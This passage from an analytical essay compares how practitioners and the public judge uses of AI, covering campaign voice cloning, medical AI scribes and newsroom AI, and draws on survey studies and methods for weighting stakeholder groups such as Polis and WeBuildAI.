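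The results also depend on the choice of groups. If the public were split into two groups with identical views, the Polis score for A would drop to about 0.04 and the score for B to 0.22, even though nobody had changed their mind. The Computational Democracy Project acknowledges that scores can vary a lot with this choice. Polis normally groups people by how they vote, not by occupation, so consultants and voters who dislike cloned voices might end up in the same group. But The Computational Democracy Project's *Opinion Group* notes that an algorithm needn't define the groups, so a legislature could separate practitioners from the public.

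Blair and colleagues propose a method that avoids relying on one set of groups. For each of the other statements, it splits participants into those who approve it and those who don't, then checks how well the statement of interest does on both sides and averages the results. This gives whoever runs the exercise less discretion, though the averages still depend on which statements people submit.

### Letting the groups choose their own weights

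In all of these methods, an outsider decides how much each group counts. Lee, Kusbit, Kahng and colleagues (2019) let the groups decide this themselves in *WeBuildAI*, a year-long project with 412 Food Rescue. Volunteers for this Pittsburgh nonprofit drive surplus food from donors such as grocery stores to organizations such as food pantries and shelters. The staff chose the recipients by hand, often for convenience, and 20 percent of the organizations received 70 percent of the donations. The nonprofit wanted an algorithm to distribute the food more fairly.

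The researchers recruited 23 participants from the staff, recipient organizations, volunteers and donors. Each participant repeatedly chose between pairs of possible recipients that differed in travel time, local poverty, when they last received a donation and other factors. The researchers used these choices to train a model of each person's priorities. Fifteen participants also wrote explicit scoring rules, and could then pick whichever represented them better, the model or their own rules.

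When a donation arrives, every model ranks the possible recipients, and the system combines the rankings using the Borda rule. If there are ten possible recipients, for example, first place earns nine points, second place eight, and last place none. The system shows the top twelve organizations to a staff member, who makes the final choice.

The researchers asked participants whether each group's votes should count equally, and all but one said no. On average, they gave 46 percent of the voting power to 412 Food Rescue's staff, 24 percent to recipient organizations, 19 percent to volunteers and 11 percent to donors. Of the 15 people who answered, 13 put the staff first because they run the operation and know the most about it. Fourteen, including the donors themselves, put donors last or tied for last because donors have no further part in the process after handing over the food.

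Each group's votes were then shared equally among its members.

Only three staff members took part, so each of their models had about 15 votes out of 100, compared with 3 for each of the eight people from recipient organizations.

Participants seem to have weighted the groups mostly by knowledge and involvement. Brighouse and Fleurbaey would object that the staff's knowledge entitles them to be heard but not to extra votes, at least on how to trade fairness against driving time. The procedure is also partly circular, because the researchers set the unequal weights by averaging the participants' answers, which gave each person an equal say in who should have more influence. Someone always has to decide how the voting rule will be chosen, and an equal say is probably the easiest starting point to defend.

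In a simulation on 1,760 past donations, the algorithm gave the less favored half of the organizations about 20 percent of donations, up from about 5 percent under the staff. It also sent food to poorer neighborhoods and cut the median trip from 6.15 miles to 5.5. But Lee and colleagues compared the algorithm with busy staff and with random choice, not with the same algorithm under equal weights. The improvement may come more from ranking every organization consistently than from the 46 percent weight. The groups also agreed on a good deal, all giving priority to short distances and to organizations in greater need.

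Asking people directly corrected at least one mistake. Staff had assumed that volunteers cared most about short drives, but some volunteers cared just as much about the recipients' needs. One staff member concluded that she had probably been hearing only from the volunteers who minded long drives.

The people who ate the food had no vote, so employees of the pantries and shelters represented their interests. The researchers explained that 412 Food Rescue had no contact details for recipients, who generally knew nothing about how the food reached them. That is a fair reason not to ask them about delivery routes. But designing the algorithm also meant deciding how much extra driving a poor neighborhood's need could justify, and the people who depended on the food had more at stake in that decision than anyone who voted.

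## Whether the gap comes from knowledge, interest or values

How much weight a consultant's approval of synthetic voices deserves depends partly on the reason for it. Consultants may know something that voters don't, such as how rarely a labeled voice fools anyone. Voters might change their minds if they learned it too, so the gap would be a reason to listen to consultants. But consultants may approve of synthetic voices because they make money from them. Their approval would then be weak evidence that the voices are harmless, and the public's judgment should count for more. Or the two groups may agree on the facts but disagree about whether campaigns should address people this way at all, in which case neither could ask the other to defer to its expertise.

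Voters have interests too, but a voter who objects to being fooled by an ad is reporting a harm to herself, while a consultant who calls the same ad harmless is judging how it affects other people.

Each explanation predicts a different pattern. If knowledge causes the gap, people who understand AI but have no financial stake in it should side with practitioners, and members of the public should move toward practitioners' views as they learn more. If interest causes it, the gap should be widest on questions about money and jobs, and practitioners who gain less from a use should approve of it less. If values cause it, the groups should still disagree when they agree on a use's risks and benefits. These patterns are hard to separate because someone who works with AI usually knows more about it, earns more from it, and may have liked it more to begin with.

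Most of the relevant surveys compare the public with AI experts rather than with practitioners. They can help show whether technical knowledge alone makes people more tolerant of AI in politics, but they aren't direct evidence about consultants.

### Different estimates or different weights

*Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2025) compared 1,100 members of the German public with 119 academic AI experts, most of them also in Germany. AI & Society published the peer-reviewed version, *Charting the AI perception gap*, in April 2026. The researchers wrote 71 short scenarios about what AI might do within ten years, such as carrying out medical diagnoses or writing news independently. Each person rated 15 randomly chosen scenarios for likelihood, personal risk, usefulness, and whether the development would be good or bad overall.

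In the 2025 preprint, experts rated risk at 19 on average and the public at 35, on a scale from −100 to +100. Experts rated benefit at 15 and the public at −5. The overall verdict was −4 among experts and −20 among the public. Both verdicts were negative, but the scenarios included AI destroying humanity, so the difference between the groups is more informative than either average.

The researchers then estimated how much people's risk and benefit ratings contributed to their overall verdicts. Risk had about half the weight of benefit among the public, and about a third among experts. This difference could lead to opposite verdicts even when people agree on the risks and benefits. Suppose everyone rates a use 2 for benefit and 5 for risk. Giving risk half the weight of benefit produces a verdict of 2 − 2.5 = −0.5, while giving it a third produces 2 − 1.67 = +0.33. More information about the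 use would not resolve a disagreement of this kind.

That example leaves out a constant that each group's equation also contains. The full equations in the preprint, converted to the same scale, are

public's verdict = −3.6 − 0.361 × risk + 0.703 × benefit

experts' verdict = −10.1 − 0.195 × risk + 0.623 × benefit

The constant in the experts' equation is lower, so they were harsher than the public on anything they considered neither risky nor useful. This offsets much of their leniency about risk. Putting each group's average ratings into each equation measures the combined effect of the weights and the constant.

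| | Public's average ratings | Experts' average ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Public's equation | −20 | 0 |
| Experts' equation | −20 | −4 |

The public's verdict would stay at −20 if the public kept its own ratings but used the experts' equation. It would rise by 20 points, more than the whole gap of 16, if the public kept its own equation but used the experts' ratings. About 14 of those points come from the benefit ratings and 6 from the risk ratings. So the two groups disagree mainly about how useful AI will be, and less about how dangerous it is.

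Brauner and colleagues put more emphasis on the weights, and concluded that experts discount risk more than the public does. This difference appears in comparisons between people but almost disappears in comparisons between scenarios, which come closer to measuring how each group judges a particular use. Across the 71 scenarios, an extra point of risk lowered the verdict by 0.48 points among experts and 0.50 among the public.

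This seems to favor the knowledge explanation, because risk and usefulness sound like matters of fact. But people who dislike a technology tend to rate it as both riskier and less useful, so their ratings may partly reflect that dislike. Among the public, people who rated the risks higher tended to rate the benefits lower (a correlation of −0.64, where −1 is a perfect inverse relationship). The link was much weaker among experts, at −0.30. Experts may know enough to see that a tool can be both useful and dangerous, or they may just have weaker general feelings for or against AI.

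The risk question also asked about risk "for yourself personally", and an AI researcher may really face less of it than a factory worker. For the scenario that AI threatens "my professional future", experts put the risk at −13 and the public at 15, and both could be right about themselves. This difference in personal risk probably doesn't explain much of the overall gap. The researchers also asked about risk to society, but they dropped that question from their analysis because both groups' answers were so close to their answers about personal risk.

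Experts were more negative than the public about AI that supervises people's behavior in public (−51 against −22) and about AI dividing society (−78 against −40). The preprint's text reverses the second comparison, but its table of ratings is clear. Experts were also more negative about AI that writes news independently (−39 against −23), but each expert average rests on only about 25 ratings, so a difference of that size could be chance. If technical knowledge simply removed people's fears, experts should have been more positive about these uses too.

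### Whether technical knowledge makes people more tolerant

The Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan polling organization, has asked Americans about some of the same subjects. *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) reports its surveys of 5,410 adults and 1,013 AI experts from August to October 2024. Pew drew the experts from authors and presenters at 21 AI conferences on subjects from technical research to business, policy and ethics.

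| Opinion | AI experts | US adults |
|---|---|---|
| AI will have a positive effect on the US over the next 20 years | 56% | 17% |
| AI will have a positive effect on how people do their jobs | 73% | 23% |
| AI will lead to fewer jobs | 39% | 64% |
| AI will lead to fewer jobs for truck drivers | 62% | 33% |
| More use of AI will benefit them personally | 76% | 24% |
| AI will have a positive effect on elections | About 10% | About 10% |
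| Highly concerned about people getting inaccurate information from AI | 70% | 66% |
| More worried that government will regulate AI too little than too much | 56% | About 60% |

The row on elections is the most relevant to campaigns. AI experts know much more than the public about how AI works and are far more optimistic about it in general, yet almost none of them expect it to be good for elections. Few people in either group expect it to be good for news. So understanding the technology doesn't seem to make people more comfortable with AI in politics.

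This is still indirect evidence about synthetic voices. An expert could expect deepfakes to damage elections and still see no harm in a clearly labeled recording of a candidate's real words. Pew didn't ask about such recordings. The experts also know little about campaigns, so their answers don't rule out that consultants have learned something reassuring from running ads.

Knowledge does seem to matter on some other questions. Experts were less likely than the public to expect job losses in general but nearly twice as likely to expect them for truck drivers, presumably because they knew more about driverless vehicles. If experts were merely enthusiastic about AI, they should have been optimistic about truck drivers too. If the public deferred to experts on this question, it would worry more about truck drivers' jobs.

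Loakman and Lin (2026) provide another small test in *Do as I Say, Not as You Do*. In 2025 they surveyed 212 members of the public and 76 AI experts (people who research or build AI, whom they call "practitioners"), mostly in Europe. About 30 percent of the public respondents worked in technology outside AI, and their answers did not differ significantly from those of the other public respondents. If a technical background were enough to make people accept AI, their answers should have been closer to the experts'. But there were only about 60 of them, so the survey could easily have missed a modest difference. Also, someone who maintains a company's network doesn't necessarily know much about language models.

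The same survey suggests that AI experts may not share one opinion. Only a third of its experts expected AI to be good for society in the long run, compared with Pew's 56 percent for the United States. Loakman and Lin recruited through university mailing lists, social media and industry contacts, and encouraged people to pass the survey on, so their experts may have been unusually pessimistic. They were still more optimistic than the public respondents, only 10 percent of whom expected AI to be good for society.

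Pew's newer figures for the public, from September 2025, show that Americans remained more concerned than excited about AI and that most wanted more control over its use, according to Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) in *Public Acceptance of Various Ways to Use and Treat AI*. The 2024 surveys are better for comparing the groups because Pew questioned both at about the same time, but those surveys are getting old. Only a third of adults had ever used a chatbot then, whereas most of the likely voters in Greenwood's 2026 poll used AI tools a few times a month. If experience changes people's minds, the gap may have changed too.

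### Who expects to gain

The largest gap in the Pew table is on personal benefit, where experts are 52 points more positive than the public, and the gap on how people do their jobs is almost as large. The interest explanation predicts this pattern, since AI experts' careers depend on AI and many other people fear losing work to it. In the same surveys, 56 percent of the public but only 25 percent of experts were highly concerned about job losses.

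When practitioners and the public differ on whether AI will benefit them personally, they aren't necessarily disagreeing. An AI researcher who expects to benefit and a translator who expects to lose work may both be right. Someone's personal interest is a reason to discount their judgment only if it distorts their beliefs about other people, for example if the researcher concludes from her own good prospects that translators have nothing to worry about.

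Pew's comparison by employer is better evidence of that. Among experts at universities, 60 percent had little or no confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 39 percent of experts at companies. Both groups have technical knowledge, so it is hard to attribute the 21-point difference to a lack of it. The company experts were not more trusting in general either, since 48 percent of them lacked confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI, close to the 56 percent of university experts who did.

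This result could have explanations other than bias. People who distrust AI companies may avoid working for them, and those who do work for them may have seen careful safety work that outsiders haven't. The result is still a reason to ask who employs the experts on a panel. A legislature that heard only from company researchers would probably form a more favorable view of AI companies than most AI experts hold.

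Sex makes an even larger difference than employer. Among Pew's experts, 63 percent of men expected AI to have a positive effect on the country, compared with 36 percent of women. Women in the general public were also less positive than men, but by 10 points. Most of the experts were men, which slightly inflates the gap between experts and the public. If half of the experts had been women, and men and women had answered as they did, about 50 percent of experts would have been positive instead of 56, and the gap would have been 33 points instead of 39. Men also made up four in five of the German experts, compared with about half of the German public.

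Women and men at the same kinds of conferences presumably know about the same amount, although they may work on different subjects. So either they want different things from AI or they expect it to affect them differently. The second explanation has some support, since 81 percent of male experts expected to benefit personally, compared with 64 percent of female experts. Seventy-five percent of all the experts said that AI designers take men's views into account at least somewhat well, but only 44 percent said the same about women's views. A woman who expects AI to work less well for people like her has a personal interest in the matter, but she may also be right about how well it will work.

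Interest and values are harder to separate on copyright. Loakman and Lin asked whether companies should be able to train models on publicly available data, such as social media posts and YouTube videos, without people's explicit informed consent. Thirty-one percent of experts said yes, compared with 4 percent of the public. Better information about how training works would not obviously settle this disagreement, because it concerns what companies owe the people who made the material. Loakman and Lin suggest that experts may find it burdensome to contact rights holders, and that they have a potential conflict of interest because easier access to data could help their careers.

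That seems right, but 64% of experts opposed training without consent, even though a ban would make their own work harder. Their opposition should count for more than the other experts' approval because it goes against their own interest.

### Objections that go beyond risk

People may also object to a use of AI for reasons largely unrelated to how much harm they expect. Eriksson and colleagues asked 589 American adults about 100 ways of using or treating AI, from drafting office emails to launching nuclear weapons. Each person considered 12. They first reported their experience with each one, then ticked whether it was risky, dishonest or unnatural, and whether it benefited someone or reduced accountability. Finally, they rated how acceptable it was from 1 to 7.

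The researchers predicted each use's average acceptability from the share of people who ticked each quality. They fitted a model to 99 uses, predicted the remaining one, and repeated this until each of the 100 had been left out once. The five qualities accounted for 91 percent of the variation in acceptability between uses. Risk and benefit alone accounted for 70 percent.

For example, only 34 percent of people thought it was risky to justify a personal decision by citing an AI's advice, as in "I'm breaking up with you because my AI recommended it". But 81 percent said it reduced accountability, 67 percent said it was unnatural, and on average people rated its acceptability 2.1 out of 7. Telling these people that the AI gave excellent advice would answer an objection that most of them hadn't made.

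The 91 percent figure probably overstates how well the model explains people's judgments, since someone who dislikes a use may tick every bad quality on the list. To check this, the researchers measured the qualities separately among people who accepted a use and people who rejected it, then averaged the two. The model then explained 47 percent of the variation. This method also removes some real differences in what people believe, so the true figure probably lies between 47 and 91 percent.

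The two sides agreed fairly well on which uses were risky, with a correlation of 0.69 between their ratings, and largely agreed on which were dishonest or unnatural. But the correlation was only 0.20 for which uses were beneficial. In Germany, too, most of the gap between experts and the public came from their ratings of benefits. Two different studies therefore suggest that disagreements about AI are less about its dangers than about its benefits.

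Safety evidence may therefore fail to win the public over. A consultant could prove that a chatbot never misstates a candidate's positions, and a voter might still see no point in talking to it. It may also be hard to tell whether that voter lacks information. She might not know that the bot answers questions at midnight, or she might know and not consider it a benefit.

The list of 100 uses didn't include campaign ads, but the results for organizations' uses of AI suggest one reason labels do so little to change voters' minds about synthetic voices. Dishonesty and unnaturalness both lowered acceptability a great deal, unnaturalness slightly more. If a label cut the share of people who considered a voice dishonest by 50 percentage points, the model would predict a rise in acceptability of about 1.1 points on the seven-point scale. But the label wouldn't make the voice more natural, so that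 objection would remain. Voters and consultants may differ on this point, but that is a guess, because nobody seems to have asked either group whether they find labeled voices unnatural.

### Whether using AI changes people's minds

People in this study who used AI more were also more accepting of it. The correlation between general experience with AI and acceptance was 0.22. For experience with a particular use, the typical correlation was 0.34 for personal uses and 0.21 for organizations' uses. The correlation for organizations' uses is interesting because people often don't choose to deal with an organization's AI, as when a company replaces its customer service staff with a chatbot.

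Eriksson and colleagues suggest a feedback loop in which people adopt the uses they find acceptable, become more accepting as they gain experience, and then adopt more. That may happen, but the study questioned each person only once, so it can't show whether use leads to approval or the reverse. The same problem affects the 20-point difference between consultants who use AI daily and those who don't. To separate the two effects, researchers would have to follow the same people over time, or give AI tools to a randomly chosen group and see whether their views changed.

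Experienced users also saw more benefit and less risk, dishonesty and unnaturalness in the uses they knew. These perceptions accounted statistically for about 44 percent of the link between experience and acceptance. People who started out enthusiastic would have given much the same answers as people who had learned what the tools are really like, so these results don't settle whether knowledge explains the link.

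Even if experience caused all of the extra acceptance, the effect would be modest. With a correlation of 0.22, someone with more general AI experience than about 98 percent of people would be expected to be more accepting than only about 67 percent. Among people who had used chatbots, Pew's surveys found that 61 percent of experts but only 33 percent of the public said chatbots had been extremely or very helpful to them. Experts use these tools more and probably use them better, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of experience, but it suggests that trying a chatbot wouldn't turn most members of the public into enthusiasts.

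### From AI experts to campaign consultants

Much of this evidence doesn't apply to consultants. AI experts' optimism about jobs and their own prospects reflects careers in building AI, while a consultant earns money from particular ads and might lose some of that work if campaigns could make the ads themselves. The difference between company and university researchers shows that opinions can vary with type of employer, but not how much selling synthetic ads affects a consultant's views. The findings on experience are more relevant, because most consultants use AI as ordinary users do, but they concern members of the public judging everyday uses rather than professionals judging their own work.

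Technical knowledge looks like the weakest explanation for the gap on disclosed candidate audio. Most consultants don't have it, and the AI experts who do are as pessimistic about elections as everyone else. Lundgren and Tallberg's survey of seven countries also supports this view, since people who knew more about AI were more in favor of regulating it. Consultants may still know things about audiences that neither voters nor AI experts know.

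Self-interest can't be the whole explanation, because consultants reject undisclosed fakes almost as firmly as voters do. Someone who cared only about income would have little reason to reject a fake that worked. Self-interest could still affect judgments in less clear cases, where a consultant can tell herself that a label solves the problem. A difference in values is also plausible. Many consultants seem to think that a synthetic voice is acceptable once nobody is deceived, while most voters still object to it. But the same answers could come from a disagreement about facts, if voters doubt that anyone will notice the label and consultants assume that people will.

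Researchers could test this fairly cheaply by telling both consultants and voters the result of a listener test and then asking them again. If most listeners had understood the label and voters then became much more accepting, the gap would have been partly about facts. If few had understood it and consultants still approved, researchers could test for interest by comparing consultants whose firms sell synthetic audio with those whose firms don't. Professionals who have AI used on them offer another test of interest, because their knowledge stays the same while their position changes.

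## Whether the gap looks the same in medicine and journalism

If consultants accept unpopular uses of AI because they work for candidates and not for voters, we would expect physicians to disagree less with their patients, whose interests they have a duty to serve. Journalists fall in between, because most accept a duty to inform their readers but also answer to employers who want more stories for less money.

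Surveys in medicine and journalism rarely use the same question for practitioners and the public, so they can show a large gap or a reversal, but not a difference of a few points.

### Physicians and patients

The American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026) covers 1,692 American physicians, who answered in January and February. Of these, 72 percent named at least one use of AI at work, up from 48 percent in 2024. This is a better estimate of how many use AI than the "over 80 percent" in the survey's summary. That figure, 81 percent before rounding, includes 9 percent who weren't sure which AI tools their practice offered.

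Physicians mostly use AI for reading and paperwork. Thirty-nine percent use it to summarize medical research and standards of care, 30 percent to write discharge instructions, care plans or progress notes, and 28 percent to document visits and billing codes. Only 17 percent use it to help with diagnosis.

Patients seem to want a similar division of labor. Busch, Hoffmann and colleagues (2025), in *Multinational Attitudes Toward AI in Health Care and Diagnostics Among Hospital Patients*, surveyed 13,806 patients at 74 hospitals in 43 countries. Fifty-eight percent had a positive view of AI in medicine, but 73 percent preferred physicians to lead decisions, even if that made the decisions slightly less accurate. A hospital couldn't win these patients over just by showing that its AI makes fewer mistakes.

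The sickest patients had the most negative views of AI. Of 199 patients in poor health, 29 percent had a rather negative view, compared with 5 percent of those in very good health. That difference is too large to be due to chance, even with a group this small. Sick patients may be gloomier about many things, or they may have more to lose if an AI tool is wrong. Either way, a hospital that went by its average patient would give their views little weight, because they made up less than 2 percent of the sample. The true share of very sick patients was probably higher, since people had to be well enough to fill in the questionnaire unaided.

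Hospital staff gave the 2023 survey to any patients willing to take it, about half of whom were in radiology departments. So it is better evidence of how patients differ from one another than of what patients in general think today.

Only one of these surveys included both physicians and patients. In *Assessment of Patient and Physician Sentiment on Artificial Intelligence Use*, Saasouh, Ghanem and colleagues (2025) surveyed 382 physicians and 760 patients in the United States. Most people in both groups were comfortable with AI-supported medical decisions or neutral about them, and about a third of each group favored combining human and AI input. These results show little sign of a gap, but grouping "comfortable" with "neutral" could hide one if most physicians were comfortable and most patients were only neutral.

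The physicians in diagnostic specialties had more reservations than those who perform procedures. Diagnosticians may know more about how AI fails at their work, or they may worry that it will take the work away.

A second comparison does suggest a gap. United States of Care, an organization that studies what people need from health care, compared its own 2024 poll of 2,517 adults with a 2025 survey of 1,001 physicians that was sponsored by athenahealth, which sells software to medical practices. Sixty-four percent of the physicians were comfortable using AI for clinical documentation, while 49 percent of the adults were comfortable with AI recording conversations and taking notes. The physicians didn't know who the sponsor was, which makes it less likely that the sponsorship biased their answers. But "documentation" includes a lot of form-filling that no patient would notice, while the adults'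 question mentioned recording. The 15-point gap could easily have been smaller if both groups had answered the same question.

### Consent to AI note-taking

An ambient AI scribe records a consultation and drafts the clinical note, which the physician is supposed to check. This is a good place to look for disagreement about disclosure, because the tool saves the physician time by recording what the patient says.

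*Ambient AI in primary care* reports an August 2025 survey of 1,003 British general practitioners, of whom 141 used an AI scribe. Eighty percent of these users spent less time on documentation, but 32 percent saw errors often or always. Only 63 percent routinely asked patients for consent, although users reported that no more than 10 percent of patients refused.

The low refusal rate might mean that patients don't mind, but it also depends on what they hear first. In *Informed Consent for Ambient Documentation Using Generative AI in Ambulatory Care*, 84 of 103 patients (82 percent) agreed to AI note-taking after a brief explanation. Only 57 (55 percent) agreed when given details about the AI's features, the storage of their data and the companies involved. So two physicians could both ask for consent and get quite different answers. Patients may also find it harder to refuse their own doctor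 at the start of an appointment than to refuse in a study.

Many physicians couldn't explain ambient scribes to patients in more detail even if they wanted to. In *Impact of Ambient Scribes on Primary Care Communication Pathways*, physicians often struggled to answer concerns about where the data goes, who can see it and what a breach would mean. Some avoided introducing the scribe at all in certain visits.

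Physicians also seem to care less than patients about formal rules on disclosure. The American Medical Association asked physicians to rank seven regulatory actions by how much each would increase their trust in AI and likelihood of adopting it. Clear liability rules came first, and requirements for patient consent and disclosure came last. By contrast, 77 percent of adults in the United States of Care poll thought that patients should know when AI plays a part in their care. The ranking is weaker evidence than it looks, because a physician who firmly believes in telling patients could still put disclosure last. Telling patients doesn't make a tool more trustworthy to the physician. The British consent figures are more persuasive because they concern what doctors do.

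Patients stand to gain from a scribe, whereas a voter who hears a cloned voice in an ad gets no comparable benefit. For *Patient Attitudes Toward Ambient Voice Technology*, researchers collected patients' comments before one American medical center introduced the technology. Of 1,567 comments about benefits, 42 percent concerned better human interaction, such as a doctor having more time to notice emotions, and only 15 percent concerned benefits to doctors and staff. Accuracy was the most common worry, at 39 percent of 1,330 comments about concerns.

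The disagreement in medicine seems to be more about how much physicians must tell patients before using AI than about whether they may use it. In campaigns, by contrast, most voters want disclosure but still reject a synthetic voice even when the campaign discloses it.

### Journalists and readers

For *Generative AI and News Report 2025*, Simon, Nielsen and Fletcher (2025) surveyed about 2,000 people in each of six countries (Argentina, Denmark, France, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States) on how comfortable they were with AI doing most of the work on various news tasks under some human oversight. The closest match among surveys of journalists is the Reuters Institute's *AI adoption by UK journalists and their newsrooms*, a late 2024 survey of what 1,004 British journalists used AI for.

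| Task | Public comfortable with AI doing it | UK journalists who use AI for it at least monthly |
|---|---|---|
| Editing spelling and grammar | 55% | 30% |
| Translation | 53% | 33% |
| Writing headlines | 41% | 16% (any part of an article, such as a headline) |
| Researching a story | 38% | 22% |
| Writing the text of an article | 33% | 10% (first drafts) |
| Creating a realistic image when no photo exists | 26% | 6% (any still image) |
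| Creating an artificial presenter or author | 19% | No counterpart |

One column measures journalists' use of AI and the other measures public unease, so subtracting one from the other would be meaningless. Journalists may use a tool because an editor tells them to, or avoid it because the task isn't part of their job. Still, journalists use AI most for the tasks that make the public least uneasy, and least for those that make it most uneasy. The two orders differ only between neighboring tasks. If journalists and readers disagreed widely about what is acceptable, the orders would probably differ more.

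The Reuters Institute study of journalists reports that 74 percent of the public were "not in favour" of realistic AI images. That figure includes everyone except the 26 percent who were comfortable, so it also counts people who were neutral or didn't know. It isn't comparable with the share of voters who call a campaign's use of AI unacceptable.

Journalists are also much gloomier about AI than physicians. Sixty-two percent of the British journalists saw it as a large or very large threat to journalism, and 60 percent were extremely concerned about its effect on public trust, while three quarters of the American physicians thought AI gave them an advantage in caring for patients. Journalists and readers do share a worry about trust. In the six countries, people who expected AI to make news less trustworthy outnumbered those who expected it to make news more trustworthy by 19 percentage points.

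Journalists who knew more about AI were more concerned about its effects, but those who used it daily were considerably less concerned. Consultants who use AI daily are also more tolerant of it. Daily users may be more tolerant out of habit, or because people who take up AI early are more tolerant to begin with. Either explanation fits the pattern better than knowledge, which should have made the more knowledgeable journalists less concerned too.

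There is more disagreement about disclosure. When the Local Media Association and the nonprofit Trusting News surveyed over 1,400 American consumers of local news, 98 percent wanted to know whether their newsroom had used AI. That figure is probably too high for the general public, because newsrooms invited their own audiences and about half of the respondents were 65 or older. Still, only 42 percent of the British journalists said their main outlet had guidelines on AI transparency. As with physicians and scribes, journalists' use of AI seems closer to what the public accepts than their disclosure of it does.

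A 2026 edition of the public survey, which covers nine countries, provides a rough test of whether experience with AI makes people more tolerant of it in news. *AI is becoming an information gateway* (Simon, 2026) reports that weekly use of AI in the six original countries rose from 18 percent in 2024 to 34 percent in 2025 and 51 percent in 2026. Comfort with news made mostly by AI under human oversight did not rise with it, and was 21 percent in both 2024 and 2025. *AI information gateway use grows, but audiences still reject AI-made news* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that it was 19 percent across the nine countries in 2026. Adding three countries could have hidden a small rise in comfort, but not one as large as the rise in use. People can evidently use AI regularly without wanting journalists to write with it.

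### Whether duty explains the difference

The table sets the three fields side by side. The size of each gap is only as good as the questions behind it.

| | Campaigning | Medicine | Journalism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to the affected public | Weak, since consultants work for candidates | Strong, since the patient is usually the client | Moderate, since journalists serve readers but work for employers |
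| Ability to opt out | Low for ads, higher for chatbots | High for a scribe if the physician asks, low for AI behind the scenes | High, but only if readers know which outlets use AI |
| Visibility of the use | People see the ad but may not notice the AI | Low unless the physician mentions it | Low, with 24% of people seeing an AI label in a given week |
| Gap on use | 40 points on disclosed candidate audio, with voters more opposed | At most about 15 points on note-taking, with patients less comfortable (vendor survey of physicians) | No direct measure, but both sides rank tasks similarly |
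| Gap on disclosure | Most voters want it, and campaigns often omit it | Most patients want it, and over a third of British scribe users don't routinely ask for consent | Most readers want it, and many newsrooms lack guidelines |

Campaigning has the weakest duty and the largest gap, as the duty explanation predicts. But it also gives people the least chance to opt out, and the AI uses being compared differ between fields. No one asked patients in these surveys about an AI voice that imitates their doctor, which would be the fair comparison with a cloned candidate. Patients might object as strongly as voters do. Readers seem to dislike something similar, since only 19 percent were comfortable with artificial presenters or authors. The difference may be that about half of campaign practitioners approve of a kind of imitation that the public dislikes in every field. British journalists rarely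 make anything of the sort. Only 4 percent generate audio with AI every month, and 2 percent generate video.

In the six-country survey, Simon and colleagues asked people whether AI would make their experience of dealing with various groups better or worse. Optimists outnumbered pessimists by 18 points for health care professionals, while pessimists led by 3 points for the news media and by 13 for politicians and political parties. The same people answered the same question about each group, so wording can't account for the 31-point difference between health care professionals and politicians.

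The public may be responding to usefulness, since people get something they want from a doctor, a search engine or a shop. The physician's duty to patients is a weaker explanation because it doesn't fit the rest of the list. Search engine companies did better than health care professionals, at 26 points, and retailers came close, at 15, though neither owes its users anything like a physician's duty. National governments do owe duties to their citizens, but pessimists led there by 6 points.

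Honesty is another possible explanation. In 2026 people were again optimistic about AI in health care and pessimistic about politicians and the news media. *Generative AI and News Report 2026*, a summary of that year's edition on the research site fg-zettelkasten, links the pessimism to perceived dishonesty. If that is right, a code of ethics for consultants would do little to improve voters' opinion of campaign AI until voters believed campaigns followed it.

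### Judging AI from the receiving end

Practitioners sometimes take the more restrictive side. Forty-nine percent of physicians told the American Medical Association that they would never or rarely want patients to use AI to interpret pathology results, and 46 percent said so about radiology. The association overstated this in its summary, writing that nearly half would "never" want it, when only about a quarter chose that answer. Physicians' objections also depend on the use, since 68 percent would at least sometimes want patients to ask AI about medications and side effects.

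These answers count against the idea that physicians accept AI at work simply because they like the technology. But they aren't a straightforward reversal of the usual gap. A physician can often catch a mistake in an AI's reading of a scan, and most patients can't, so it is reasonable to accept the tool when a physician uses it but not when a patient does. If the AI is wrong, the harm also falls on the patient rather than on the physician who disapproved.

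Physicians are more clearly subject to someone else's decision when a hospital chooses the tools they work with. Fifty-five percent wanted a say in decisions about adopting AI, and another 30 percent wanted responsibility for carrying them out. So physicians want at least as much from their employers as patients want from physicians. An AI scribe also records both the physician and the patient. In *Informed Consent for Ambient Documentation Using Generative AI in Ambulatory Care*, clinicians had much the same concerns about data as patients, and some felt more accountable because the tool captured every interaction.

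Journalists are a closer parallel to voters, because other people send them AI-written messages. Cision, which sells software to public relations firms, surveyed nearly 1,900 journalists in 19 markets. Fifty-three percent opposed receiving AI-generated pitches or press releases, and 21 percent favored it (Abramo, 2026, *Journalists using AI to save time but don't want AI-generated pitches*). Only 21 percent said they didn't use AI tools. If the same people answered both questions, at least 32 percent of respondents use AI but object to receiving pitches or press releases generated with it.

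Cision, which ran the survey, profits from advising publicists on what journalists want. Journalists mostly use AI for brainstorming, research and transcription, and they can consistently approve of those uses while disliking AI-written text from anyone, so the result doesn't show a double standard. Readers hold roughly the same view about the news. Journalists' complaints about irrelevant pitches and unsourced claims would also apply to many human publicists, and journalists may not notice when a good pitch is AI-written.

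The public's answers show a similar split. Simon reported that 72 percent of people who get news from AI tools trust the answers. Only 12 percent of the public are comfortable with news made entirely by AI. Much of this difference must come from who chooses to ask a chatbot for news, since only 9 percent of people do so weekly. Control could also matter, because a chatbot user can ask another question or go elsewhere, while someone reading an article can't change it.

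This evidence is consistent with the idea that a person's place in the transaction, as sender or receiver, predicts their judgment better than their profession does. It doesn't prove the idea, because in every case the task, the user's skill or the quality of the output changes along with the place. Ordinary surveys can't separate place from profession, because practitioners answer questions about sending and the public answers questions about receiving. The invented figures below show why that is a problem.

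| Who judges an AI-written message | Share who accept it if place matters more | Share who accept it if profession matters more |
|---|---|---|
| Practitioners who send it | 60% | 60% |
| Practitioners who receive it | 25% | 55% |
| Members of the public who send it | 55% | 25% |
| Members of the public who receive it | 20% | 20% |

A survey that covers only the first and last rows finds a 40-point gap in both columns. Of those 40 points, 35 come from being the sender in one column and from being a practitioner in the other. The middle rows distinguish the two explanations, but researchers have collected hardly any data for them.

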